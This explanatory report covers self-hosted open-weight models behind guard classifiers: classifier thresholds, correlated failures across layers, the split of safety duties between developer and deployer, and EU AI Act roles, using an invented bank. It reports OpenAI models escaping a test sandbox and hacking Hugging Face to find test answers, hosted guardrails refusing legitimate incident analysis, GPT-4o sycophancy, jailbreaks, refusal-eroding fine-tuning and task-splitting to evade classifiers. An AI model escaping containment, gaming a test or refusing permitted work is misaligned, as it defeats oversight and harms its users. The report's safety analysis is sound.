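# Open-Weight Models Behind External Guardrails: Who Is Responsible, and How Layers Fail Together

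## How a self-hosted model and its guardrails handle a request

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, have weights that anyone may download and run under a licence. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and released its weights. A deployer is an organisation that runs the model in a product or service, and it is self-hosting if it runs the model on machines it controls instead of sending requests to the developer's service. People often call these models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, points out that most developers publish the weights without the training code or data.

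Few organisations have reason to train such a model themselves. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and most organisations will rely on commercial or open-weight ones, according to Uptime Institute's *Enterprises will deploy inference in-house* (2026). Those that choose to self-host often do so for privacy. Falconer's *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* (2026) notes that organisations in healthcare, law and finance often cannot send data to an outside service. Running a model in their own data centre avoids this problem.

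Cost can be a reason to choose an open model or an obstacle to using one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60% of the price. That is a list price for rented access, whereas a self-hosting organisation pays for hardware and staff. In a developer survey in the same publication, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, yet open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Respondents named the cost of infrastructure or computing most often as a difficulty (27%), just ahead of security, privacy or compliance (26%). Using an open model does not always mean self-hosting it, since many companies sell access to open models they run.

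Another consideration is control, because customers who use someone else's model through an API (a programming interface) have to live with the provider's decisions. Three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that US enterprises use in production this way, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). An employee of Reflection, which builds open-weight models, wrote that article. In June 2026, the developer Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on its new model after researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic would instead openly move users who asked for help with training frontier models to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever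 seen*.

Organisations that leave a hosted service for these reasons also lose the safety work that came with it, and many have yet to replace that work. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopting open-weight models are not addressing the risks.

### The path of one request

The example from here on is an invented bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers as an assistant for customers, who can reach it only through the bank's app. The assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a month. Of these, 1,000 are for harmful help, such as forging a payslip for a loan application or writing a message that impersonates the bank, and the other 999,000 are harmless. A real bank would not know this split exactly, but the example fixes it for use in later calculations.

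Suppose a customer pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it came from the bank. The bank's software first assembles the model's input from the question, the email, the earlier conversation, the bank's standing instructions and any documents it looks up. Before the model runs, a guard classifier checks some or all of this input. The classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels text as allowed or not.

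How much a guardrail examines affects both what it catches and what it wrongly flags. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the company screens everything Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 read, including files and web search results, so text that a user never typed can trigger a block. If the bank screened only the typed question, it would miss a harmful instruction hidden in the email, but screening the email too will sometimes flag innocent customers for forwarding a scam.

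The classifier produces a label or a score, and the bank's software turns that into an action. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline in which each stage returns one of three verdicts: block, allow, or escalate to a slower classifier that can handle harder cases. The bank could also rewrite the request, for instance by removing an account number, or let it through and mark it for review. The bank makes these choices even when a developer supplies the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier that reads a written policy alongside the text, and says the deployer picks the policy and decides what to do with the label. The deployer can change that classifier's rules by editing the policy, whereas a more traditional classifier learns its boundary from thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained to fit a new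 policy.

A request that passes the input classifier reaches the model, which may still decline it. The developer trained the model to refuse some requests, using examples and human feedback, and this behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do. The bank can influence it through standing instructions, further training or a switch to different weights, but there is no separate setting to adjust. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that further training can erode a model's refusals, even when the data is ordinary and well-meant. Users have also long found jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model answer what it was trained to refuse.

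The model returns a refusal as ordinary text, so the bank's software cannot tell it from an answer without a further check. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes a hosted service that reports classifier blocks and model refusals under the same status, with an additional field that can identify the classifier responsible. A self-hosting bank has to build its own system for recording this information. Without it, nobody can later tell which layer stopped a request, or which layer would have stopped it if another had been absent.

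Self-hosting also gives the bank access to the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, which a hosted service does not normally expose. Some deployers add a further layer called an activation probe, a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text.

Next, an output classifier reads the answer, preferably together with the question, because the answer alone may not show whether a description of how fake bank emails look is a warning for a worried customer or a template for a fraudster. The output classifier can take the same actions as the input classifier, but many assistants display text while the model is still generating it. Bricken and colleagues describe blocks that come after part of an answer has been sent. The bank can hold every answer until the check is complete, which makes customers wait, or it can display text immediately and accept that a late block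 leaves some of it on the screen.

Finally, the system logs the request, the answer, each layer's score and the action taken. The log does not block anything at the time, but staff or a slower classifier can later use it to compare many conversations. This can help them catch users who break a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, which a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this method among the known ways around safeguards. In some circumstances, OpenAI runs its slower reasoning classifier after the fact so that users do not wait for it. The bank cannot take back an answer that a customer has already read, but after a review it can suspend an account or change a classifier.

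### Thresholds and errors

Each safeguard on this path is a layer, and the layers running together are the stack. Every layer makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. For a classifier, the balance between the two depends largely on the threshold, which is the score at which the bank's software treats a text as harmful.

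Suppose, again with invented figures, that the bank's input classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and flags those above a threshold of 0.5. It misses 200 of the 1,000 harmful requests, a miss rate of 20%, and flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.3, the classifier misses only 100 harmful requests but flags 9,990 harmless ones, 8,991 more than before. About one in twelve flagged requests is then harmful, even though the false positive rate is only 1%, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

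A threshold may not produce the planned error rate if the scores don't match how often texts with those scores are harmful. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) calls this match important but underexplored in safeguard design.

Hosted services face the same trade-off. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the company blocks some material that is very likely benign to stay clear of dangerous material. OpenAI reports in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that the Sol version's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this can create friction for benign users. Calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how much harmful activity got through.

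A customer can still get an answer after a false positive. If the bank escalates the request about the suspicious email and a second check clears it, the customer notices at most a delay. A false refusal occurs when a harmless request gets no answer, whichever layer stopped it, and the consequences can be serious. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* recounts that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's hosted models, the models' guardrails refused a large part of the work.

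Since no threshold brings both errors to zero, deployers combine layers, an approach known as defence in depth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the hope that mechanisms which are each imperfect alone will together make a model very difficult to misuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the correct share of successful attacks only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the bank keeps the lower threshold and adds a second layer that also misses 10% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, 10 of the 1,000 harmful requests get past both layers. If the second layer misses exactly the same requests as the first, 100 get past both, and the second layer adds no protection.

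### The same request on a hosted service

If the bank rented a model through its developer's service, the customer's question about the email would go through many of the same kinds of layers, but the developer would run most of them. The bank could put its own classifiers in front of the service but could not adjust the developer's.

| Action | Hosted service | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
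| Change a classifier's policy or threshold | The developer, for all customers at once | The deployer, for its own system |
| Change the model's refusals | The developer, by updating the model | The deployer, by retraining the model or installing new weights |
| Look for misuse across users | The developer, across all its customers | The deployer, among its own users only |
| Cut off a user | The developer; the bank can also close a customer's access to its app | The deployer |
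| Withdraw the model | The developer | The deployer, for its own copy only |

Anthropic has used several of these powers on its recent models. In August 2026 it updated the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 so that far fewer benign requests would trigger it, and customers didn't have to install anything. It also offers a fallback that lets a less capable model answer in place of Fable when a classifier flags a request. A self-hosting bank could build a similar fallback, but it would have to run the second model too.

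Developers lose control over copies of a model's weights once people download them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that developers of hosted models can update safety filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of abuse or shut the system down, whereas anyone who holds downloaded weights can copy, modify and redistribute them outside the developer's view. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to illustrate the difference. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but it had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A site such as Hugging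 Face can take a model down, which makes new copies harder to find, but existing copies keep working.

Casper and colleagues also note that anyone with access to an open-weight model can trivially disable the filters around it. This is a serious worry with people who download a model to misuse it. The bank's customers, however, reach the model only through the app, as they would a hosted one, so they cannot switch off a classifier that runs on the bank's servers. The bank's own engineers can, either on purpose or through a faulty update, and there is no model developer watching the traffic who might notice.

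Repairs also depend on the bank. If the developer discovers a weakness in the model's refusals, it can publish corrected weights, but, as Tse and colleagues stress, the fix works only where deployers adopt it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company can neither add safeguards to released copies nor revoke access to them, and that some deployers will need to add extra protections themselves.

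## Dividing the safety work between the model's developer and its deployer

### What developers hand over

OpenAI publishes "system cards" for its hosted models, but it published a "model card" for gpt-oss. OpenAI says it chose this name because many different organisations will build systems around gpt-oss and decide for themselves how to keep those systems safe. Some will need extra protections to match those in OpenAI's hosted products, and each deployer has to work out whether it needs them. The bank surely does, since any customer can type anything into its assistant.

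Before the release, OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. It then simulated an attacker by giving gpt-oss-120b further training meant to make it dangerous in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Even these versions stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well, so OpenAI thought it unlikely that the release would significantly advance what open models can do in that field. This work is relevant to whether to release the weights, but it doesn't measure how often gpt-oss will help one of the bank's customers forge a payslip.

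Some of the safety duties that pass to the deployer don't look like safety work. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by their source: the "system" role first, then the deployer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier text and the results of tools. The bank's software labels each message with its role. If a programming error labeled a fraudster's email, pasted in by a customer, as a system message, the model would give the email's instructions the highest priority. The same format separates the model's reasoning from its answer to the user, and the bank's software has to keep the two apart on the screen.

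Other developers give similar advice. DeepSeek recommends that services using its reasoning model R1 add a risk control system like the one around its own service. In its model card for Llama 4 (2025), Meta says more firmly that large language models are not designed for use in isolation and that deployers should surround them with additional guardrails as required. Neither company's licence requires a guard classifier, although Meta requires Llama users to follow an acceptable use policy.

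Developers' licences tend to cover commercial terms in more detail than safety duties. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI lets anyone run, modify and sell its Kimi K3 model, provided they obey the law. A company that sells access to the model itself needs a separate agreement once its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, passes $20 million in 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". The bank's assistant would probably count as an end-user product, so the bank would not need the separate agreement, though it might have to display the name. The licence does not oblige the bank to add a classifier, keep logs or report failures. Moonshot supplies the software and its output "as is" and disclaims liability for any damage. A bank that upgrades to K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, would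 be subject to that model's own licence, which is listed on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page.

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, together with a usage policy. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the same licence. Apache 2.0 disclaims warranties and most liability, but it allows a company that redistributes the software to offer its own warranty. A supplier could therefore sell the bank a supported version of the model and accept some of the liability that the developer declined. How far these disclaimers protect a developer depends on the law.

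Moonshot did do one task that a deployer could not have done. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training material, and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, while keeping general coding skills. When Moonshot then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws, the released version scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. On the same test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% and the older K3 scored 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

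Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. The filter helped by that standard, because it lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. But a deployer who upgrades from K3 still gets a model that solves more than twice as many of these tasks as K3 does. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training on top. That may be one reason, since filtering the additional material would not remove what K3 had already learned.

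### Why the deployer might carry most of the work

Whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking, and the deployer is usually in a better position than the developer to know. Hugging Face's security team faced this problem in July 2026, while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, so the guardrails of the hosted models the team tried first blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable.

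The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. They used the model to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, though Hugging Face would normally have expected it to take days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials in the log never had to leave the company's systems.

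The hosted guardrails had little information beyond the text, and an attack log reads much the same whether the victim or the attacker submits it. Hugging Face knew who its own staff were. The bank likewise knows who its fraud investigators are, and they may need to ask how a forged payslip was made. It could give them a separate version of the assistant with a more permissive classifier and keep the strict one for customers. A developer that trains a single set of refusals for every deployer cannot treat the two groups differently.

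The deployer also controls most of what happens after the weights arrive. It chooses the thresholds, decides which documents the model can look up, holds the logs and can suspend accounts. If responsibility should go with knowledge and control, much of it belongs to the deployer.

The incident supports a narrower claim. It shows that the organisation with the relevant knowledge sometimes needs the power to decide, but not that such an organisation will build good safeguards once it has that power. Hugging Face itself says that its experience is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an incident, safety work that many deployers have not started.

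The break-in at Hugging Face shows the risk of relying on whoever controls the system. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had reduced their refusals and left off its production classifiers, relying instead on an isolated test environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software at the edge of that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had full control of the running system, knew exactly who was using it and had more expertise than almost any deployer. The bank's engineers will also sometimes have good reasons to switch off a classifier, such as measuring the model's refusals alone, and they will have fewer colleagues watching for trouble.

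A provider that checks its customers in advance can also tell a known defender from a stranger and treat them differently, so a self-hosting deployer is not always the only party that knows who the user is. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a "trusted access" programme that gives security teams use of its models' cyber capabilities. Such access would not, however, have kept the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's own systems.

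### Why the developer might carry most of the work

A deployer's classifiers don't protect against people who download the weights to misuse them. Those people face only the safeguards that the developer built into the model. Even a well-meaning deployer may skip external guardrails because they cost money or slow down responses.

A developer also gets only one chance to make each open-weight release safe. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the models involved, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. Moonshot could not do the same with K3, because other people hold copies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning that open models, as they get better at hacking, pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." The refusals that come with the weights may also offer little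 protection, since OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could train gpt-oss further to get around them.

The developer also has information that the deployer lacks. NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its own platform, notes that Moonshot's model card does not disclose the specific pretraining datasets or how the company collected and labelled them. This makes test results hard for a deployer to interpret. For example, K3 did much worse at exploiting software than its general abilities would suggest. The Decoder offers a possible explanation, based on a US official's accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so those outputs would contain few examples of it. If that is right, K3's weakness is partly a side effect of Anthropic's safeguards, and a deployer has no reason to expect it to last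 into the next version. The bank can't confirm this explanation without training information that Moonshot has.

Testing by the developer also saves each bank from wastefully repeating the same work. OpenAI's simulated attack on gpt-oss needed specialists and a training system that few deployers could match, and the result is useful to everyone who runs the model. Outside bodies can share this work once the weights are public. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether models can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete, working attack. The bank can read the results, but it will learn little about fraud from them.

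Many harms, however, do not depend on special knowledge that a developer could remove. A model that can write a polite letter can write one that impersonates a bank. Moonshot could filter malware out of its training data, but filtering out letters and payslips would hardly leave a useful model. It could train the model to refuse suspicious requests for them, but it would again face the problem of not knowing who is asking, and its choice would affect every deployer.

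Where a developer can remove knowledge from a model, doing so takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. In Baptista's report, Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Hugging Face needed a model that would accept an attack log and could analyse it. If Z.ai had removed everything related to attacks from GLM-5.2, the team might have got past the guardrails but received a poor analysis.

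The argument for having the developer do the safety work is therefore most convincing for knowledge that few legitimate users need and that could do enormous damage, such as the biosecurity material OpenAI filtered out. It is weaker for hacking, where many users are defenders, and weaker still for everyday fraud.

### Giving each duty to whoever can do it at least cost

Both arguments assign all the safety work to one party. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested a different approach to accidents, now known in law and economics as the "cheapest cost avoider" rule. It places the burden for each type of accident on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Applied to an open-weight model, the rule would make the developer responsible for some types of failure and the deployer responsible for others.

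Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 organisations run the same model and someone discovers a jailbreak that defeats its refusals. If each deployer writes and tests a new rule for its own classifier at a cost of $5,000, the total is $1,000,000. If the developer instead retrains the model for $200,000 and each deployer spends $1,000 installing and checking the new weights, the total is $400,000. The developer should therefore make the repair, but each deployer still has a duty to install it, because it protects only those who do. If half of them never install it, the total falls to $300,000, but 100 organisations remain exposed.

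Now suppose the bank wants to stop its assistant from writing messages that imitate the bank's own letters. The bank has the letters, knows its products and can describe what a fake looks like. Adding a rule against such messages to its classifier's policy might again cost $5,000. In this case the duty belongs with the bank, because the developer would have to learn the same things about all 200 organisations and then train one model to follow 200 different sets of rules.

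The rule also helps explain what happened at Hugging Face. When its team sent in the attack log, the hosted providers had no easy way to verify who had sent it, while Hugging Face could easily identify its own staff. Trusted access makes verification easier for providers, because they can check a customer once and rely on the result many times. A sensible division of duties can therefore change when someone finds an easier way to do a job.

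Costs must include harm to legitimate users, or the rule leads to bad decisions. A developer can, at almost no expense, make a model refuse every question about payslips, but this would also turn away employees who want to understand a tax deduction. These losses are hard to estimate, and the developer and the deployer each have an interest in estimating them in their own favour.

A more serious difficulty arises when several layers miss the same request. Suppose the two layers in the earlier example, which each miss 100 of the bank's 1,000 harmful requests, are the model's refusals and the bank's input classifier. If both miss the same 100, completely fixing either layer would stop them all. The developer can then blame the classifier the bank chose, and the bank can blame the refusals the developer trained, each with some justification. If the layers fail independently, only 10 requests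 get past both, so completely fixing either layer would stop only those 10. The value of fixing a layer therefore depends on how many requests both layers miss, which neither party can calculate from its own layer alone.

The bank can measure how often both layers miss the same requests, because it runs them on the same traffic, but it may be unable to find out why they miss the same ones. The model's developer can't measure this because it has neither the bank's classifier nor its customers' requests. OpenAI built its classifier gpt-oss-safeguard by further training gpt-oss, so a bank that uses both depends on one developer and much of the same training. This may make them miss the same requests, but that needs to be tested. If it does, OpenAI is far better placed than the bank to find the cause. A fair application of the rule would then require the deployer to measure and report the overlap,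 and the developers to disclose what their models and classifiers have in common.

The licences described above do not oblige anyone to do either. A developer that gives its model away "as is" may still repair it to protect its reputation, but no contract entitles the bank to a repair. Until the law or a paid supplier changes this, a deployer should plan as though it is responsible for any duty the developer has not explicitly accepted. The least-cost rule is still the most useful of the three approaches for this planning because the bank can use it, unlike arguments about who deserves most of the blame, to decide which problems to report to a developer and which to solve itself.

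Each job within the bank needs a specific person to do it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* summarises guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. Before connecting an agent to real data or infrastructure, an organisation should settle who owns it, approves its access, monitors its behaviour, reviews incidents and can stop it. The bank's assistant already looks up documents, so it is worth settling the same questions for it.

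### Duties layer by layer

The following table applies to a self-hosted model like the bank's. "Classifier's developer" can mean the model's developer, another company or the deployer's own staff, since a guard classifier may come from any of them. A layer that misses a harmful request raises no alarm, so the last column lists who holds records that could later reveal the miss, or who is likely to hear about it from someone else.

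| Layer | Who builds it | Who can test it | Who can repair it | Who sees it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Model's developer | The developer, by comparing versions with and without the filter; others can test only the finished model | The developer, in a new release | The deployer, for misuse in its own system; often nobody, for misuse of other copies |
| Refusals | Model's developer | The developer, the deployer and anyone else who downloads the weights | The developer, with new weights; the deployer, with further training | The deployer; the developer only if someone reports it |
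| Input classifier | Classifier's developer; the deployer sets the threshold and any written policy | Its developer, on general examples; the deployer, on its own traffic | The deployer, by changing the threshold or policy; its developer, by retraining | The deployer |
| Activation probe | Usually the deployer, for one particular model | The deployer | The deployer, who must also recheck it whenever the weights change | The deployer |
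| Output classifier | Classifier's developer; the deployer decides whether to hold answers until the check is complete | Its developer, on general examples; the deployer, on its own model's answers | The deployer, by changing settings; its developer, by retraining | The deployer, and the user who receives the answer |
| Logs and monitoring | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer, often after a complaint from a customer or victim |
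| The assembled stack | The deployer | The deployer, and outside testers whom it admits | The deployer, with help from a developer if the cause lies in a model or classifier | The deployer, if its logs record each layer's result separately |

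## What the law asks of developers, integrators and deployers

Developers can disclaim liability in a licence, but they still have to follow the law wherever they release a model. In the European Union, the main rules are in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which gives companies different duties depending on their role. From here on, this report assumes that the bank and its customers are in the EU.

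### The AI Act's three roles

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines these roles. The provider of a general-purpose AI model is the organisation that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, even for free. The provider of an AI system does the same with a complete system, or puts one into service for its own use. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

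In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) interprets these definitions to mean that a developer is the provider of a model it uploads to another company's site. OpenAI, rather than Hugging Face, is therefore the provider of gpt-oss.

The bank has combined a model with classifiers and its own software, and it offers the resulting assistant to customers under its own name, so it is both the assistant's provider and its deployer. Under the Act, a company that builds a model into a system, which engineers would call an integrator, is a "downstream provider".

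Companies do not always find it easy to identify their role. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells chatbots based on GPT-4 under a new name and concluded that it was a downstream provider but not a model provider. Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds tools for banks on other companies' models, obtained a legal opinion and concluded that it was usually just a distributor. Both companies left the underlying model unchanged and added instructions and document search. The companies classified themselves, and a regulator could disagree.

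A bank can also become a model provider without intending to. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, the Commission treats whoever builds it into a system for the EU market as the model's provider. The bank should check for such an exclusion before downloading a model.

### What applies now, and what is only guidance

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

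| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for models new to the EU market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers; transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
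| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

The bank's assistant already has to meet the transparency rules. Customers must know that they are talking to an AI system, and the bank must mark the assistant's text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that plain text is difficult to mark because hidden characters are easily lost and statistical watermarks slightly change which words the model chooses. Anthropic now watermarks the text of its hosted models, but a bank that hosts its own model has to add a watermark itself unless an exception applies, such as the Commission's exception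 for texts of up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Slaughter and May doubts that this exception has a clear basis in the Act.

The ban that began on 2 December is unusual because it can depend on how well a system's safeguards work. A provider can break the law even if it never intended its system to make such material, provided the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably. A recital in the European Union law, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret it, lists refusal training, guardrails on prompts and content filters as examples of safeguards.

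The bank's assistant probably falls outside this ban because it produces only text. Under the recital, safeguards should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output. This standard applies to the whole stack, so a provider covered by the ban could not defend its safeguards just by reporting each layer's miss rate, because those rates don't show how often the layers miss the same requests.

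The Act and its 2026 amendments are binding, but the European Commission's guidelines are not. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies still have reason to take the guidelines seriously, because the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Codes of practice are voluntary, and signing one does not prove that a company complies with the Act.

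### Which open-weight models qualify as open source

Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, providers of open-source models do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Under another article, open-source providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

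To qualify, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must also publish information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission says that a licence does not qualify if, for example, it forbids commercial use or requires large users to obtain a further licence. The licence may require users to credit the developer and may contain proportionate safety restrictions.

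By this test, gpt-oss and Qwen3 appear to have suitable licences, since both use Apache 2.0. Kimi K3 probably does not qualify, because companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement once their revenue passes a certain level. Llama 4 has a similar problem, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a licence. The bank is far below that number, but the exemption depends on the licence's terms for everyone.

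A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate others. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b reports 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the threshold. This rough estimate suggests that gpt-oss-120b keeps the exemption.

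Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this class, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models, but the Commission does not accept refusals or other safeguards as grounds for exclusion. Slaughter and May criticises the use of training compute as a measure of risk. A small model trained on the outputs of a larger one can acquire many of its abilities, but the compute used to train the larger model does not count.

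Because of the exemption, the bank is entitled to less information than if it used a closed model. A closed model's developer must document the model's capabilities, limitations and training data for downstream providers. The developer of an exempt open model owes the bank only the information it must publish for everyone. That information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, but it need not describe the tests behind them.

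Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists an exemption for open-source AI systems, as opposed to models. The bank can't use this exemption because it has not released its assistant under an open-source licence. Even if it had, the exemption would not remove the transparency duties for chatbots.

### Adding a filter, fine-tuning and changing the name

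Adding a guard classifier does not make the bank the provider of the model. The European Commission thinks a company becomes the model's provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A classifier that reads the model's inputs or outputs does not change the model. But the bank is already the provider of the whole assistant, so it is responsible for the classifier as part of that system.

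Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data, does change the weights. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, that threshold would be about 700,000 hours on an H100 chip. Suppose the bank fine-tunes the model on eight H100s for 100 hours, or 800 chip-hours. This is about 0.04% of the original training compute, so the bank would not become a model provider under this test.

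If the bank cannot find or estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a fixed limit instead, which is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other models. The bank's fine-tuning would use about 10²¹ operations, well below both limits.

The one-third test is a poor guide to safety, however. As Tse and colleagues warned, even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and a company could deliberately remove them with very little compute. Endal and colleagues point out that the test may miss such changes. They cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who classify removing safeguards by altering a model's parameters as a substantial modification. The Commission calls its one-third figure "indicative", so it could still decide that a change made with little compute was significant. A bank that fine-tunes its model should therefore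 record what it changed and measure the refusals again.

If the bank did become a model provider, its duties would cover only its own modification. For example, it would have to document the changes and the new training data, but not the original training. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one would too, so the bank would have to notify the Commission and assess those risks.

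Putting its name on the assistant confirms that the bank is the assistant's provider, because the definition covers anyone who puts a system into service under their own name. It does not make the bank the provider of the model. If the bank had bought a finished assistant from a software company, putting its own name on it could matter more, particularly if the assistant was a high-risk system.

### If the assistant starts to assess loans

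The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and the rules for that use now start on 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. An assistant that explains loan products would not normally be high-risk, but one that judges whether a customer can repay would be. The bank could not easily avoid the high-risk rules by having the assistant collect the information and a separate model calculate the score. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission's draft guidelines treat AI systems that work together as one system when determining whether they are high-risk.

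Suppose the bank had bought the assistant from a software company. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's amended text, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, unless a contract assigns the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
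- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The third situation would apply if the bank adapted a general customer assistant to assess loans. Slaughter and May says it is unclear whether simply using a system for a new purpose is enough. A filter added by the bank could be a substantial modification if the seller had not planned for it when assessing the system and it made loan assessments less accurate for some applicants.

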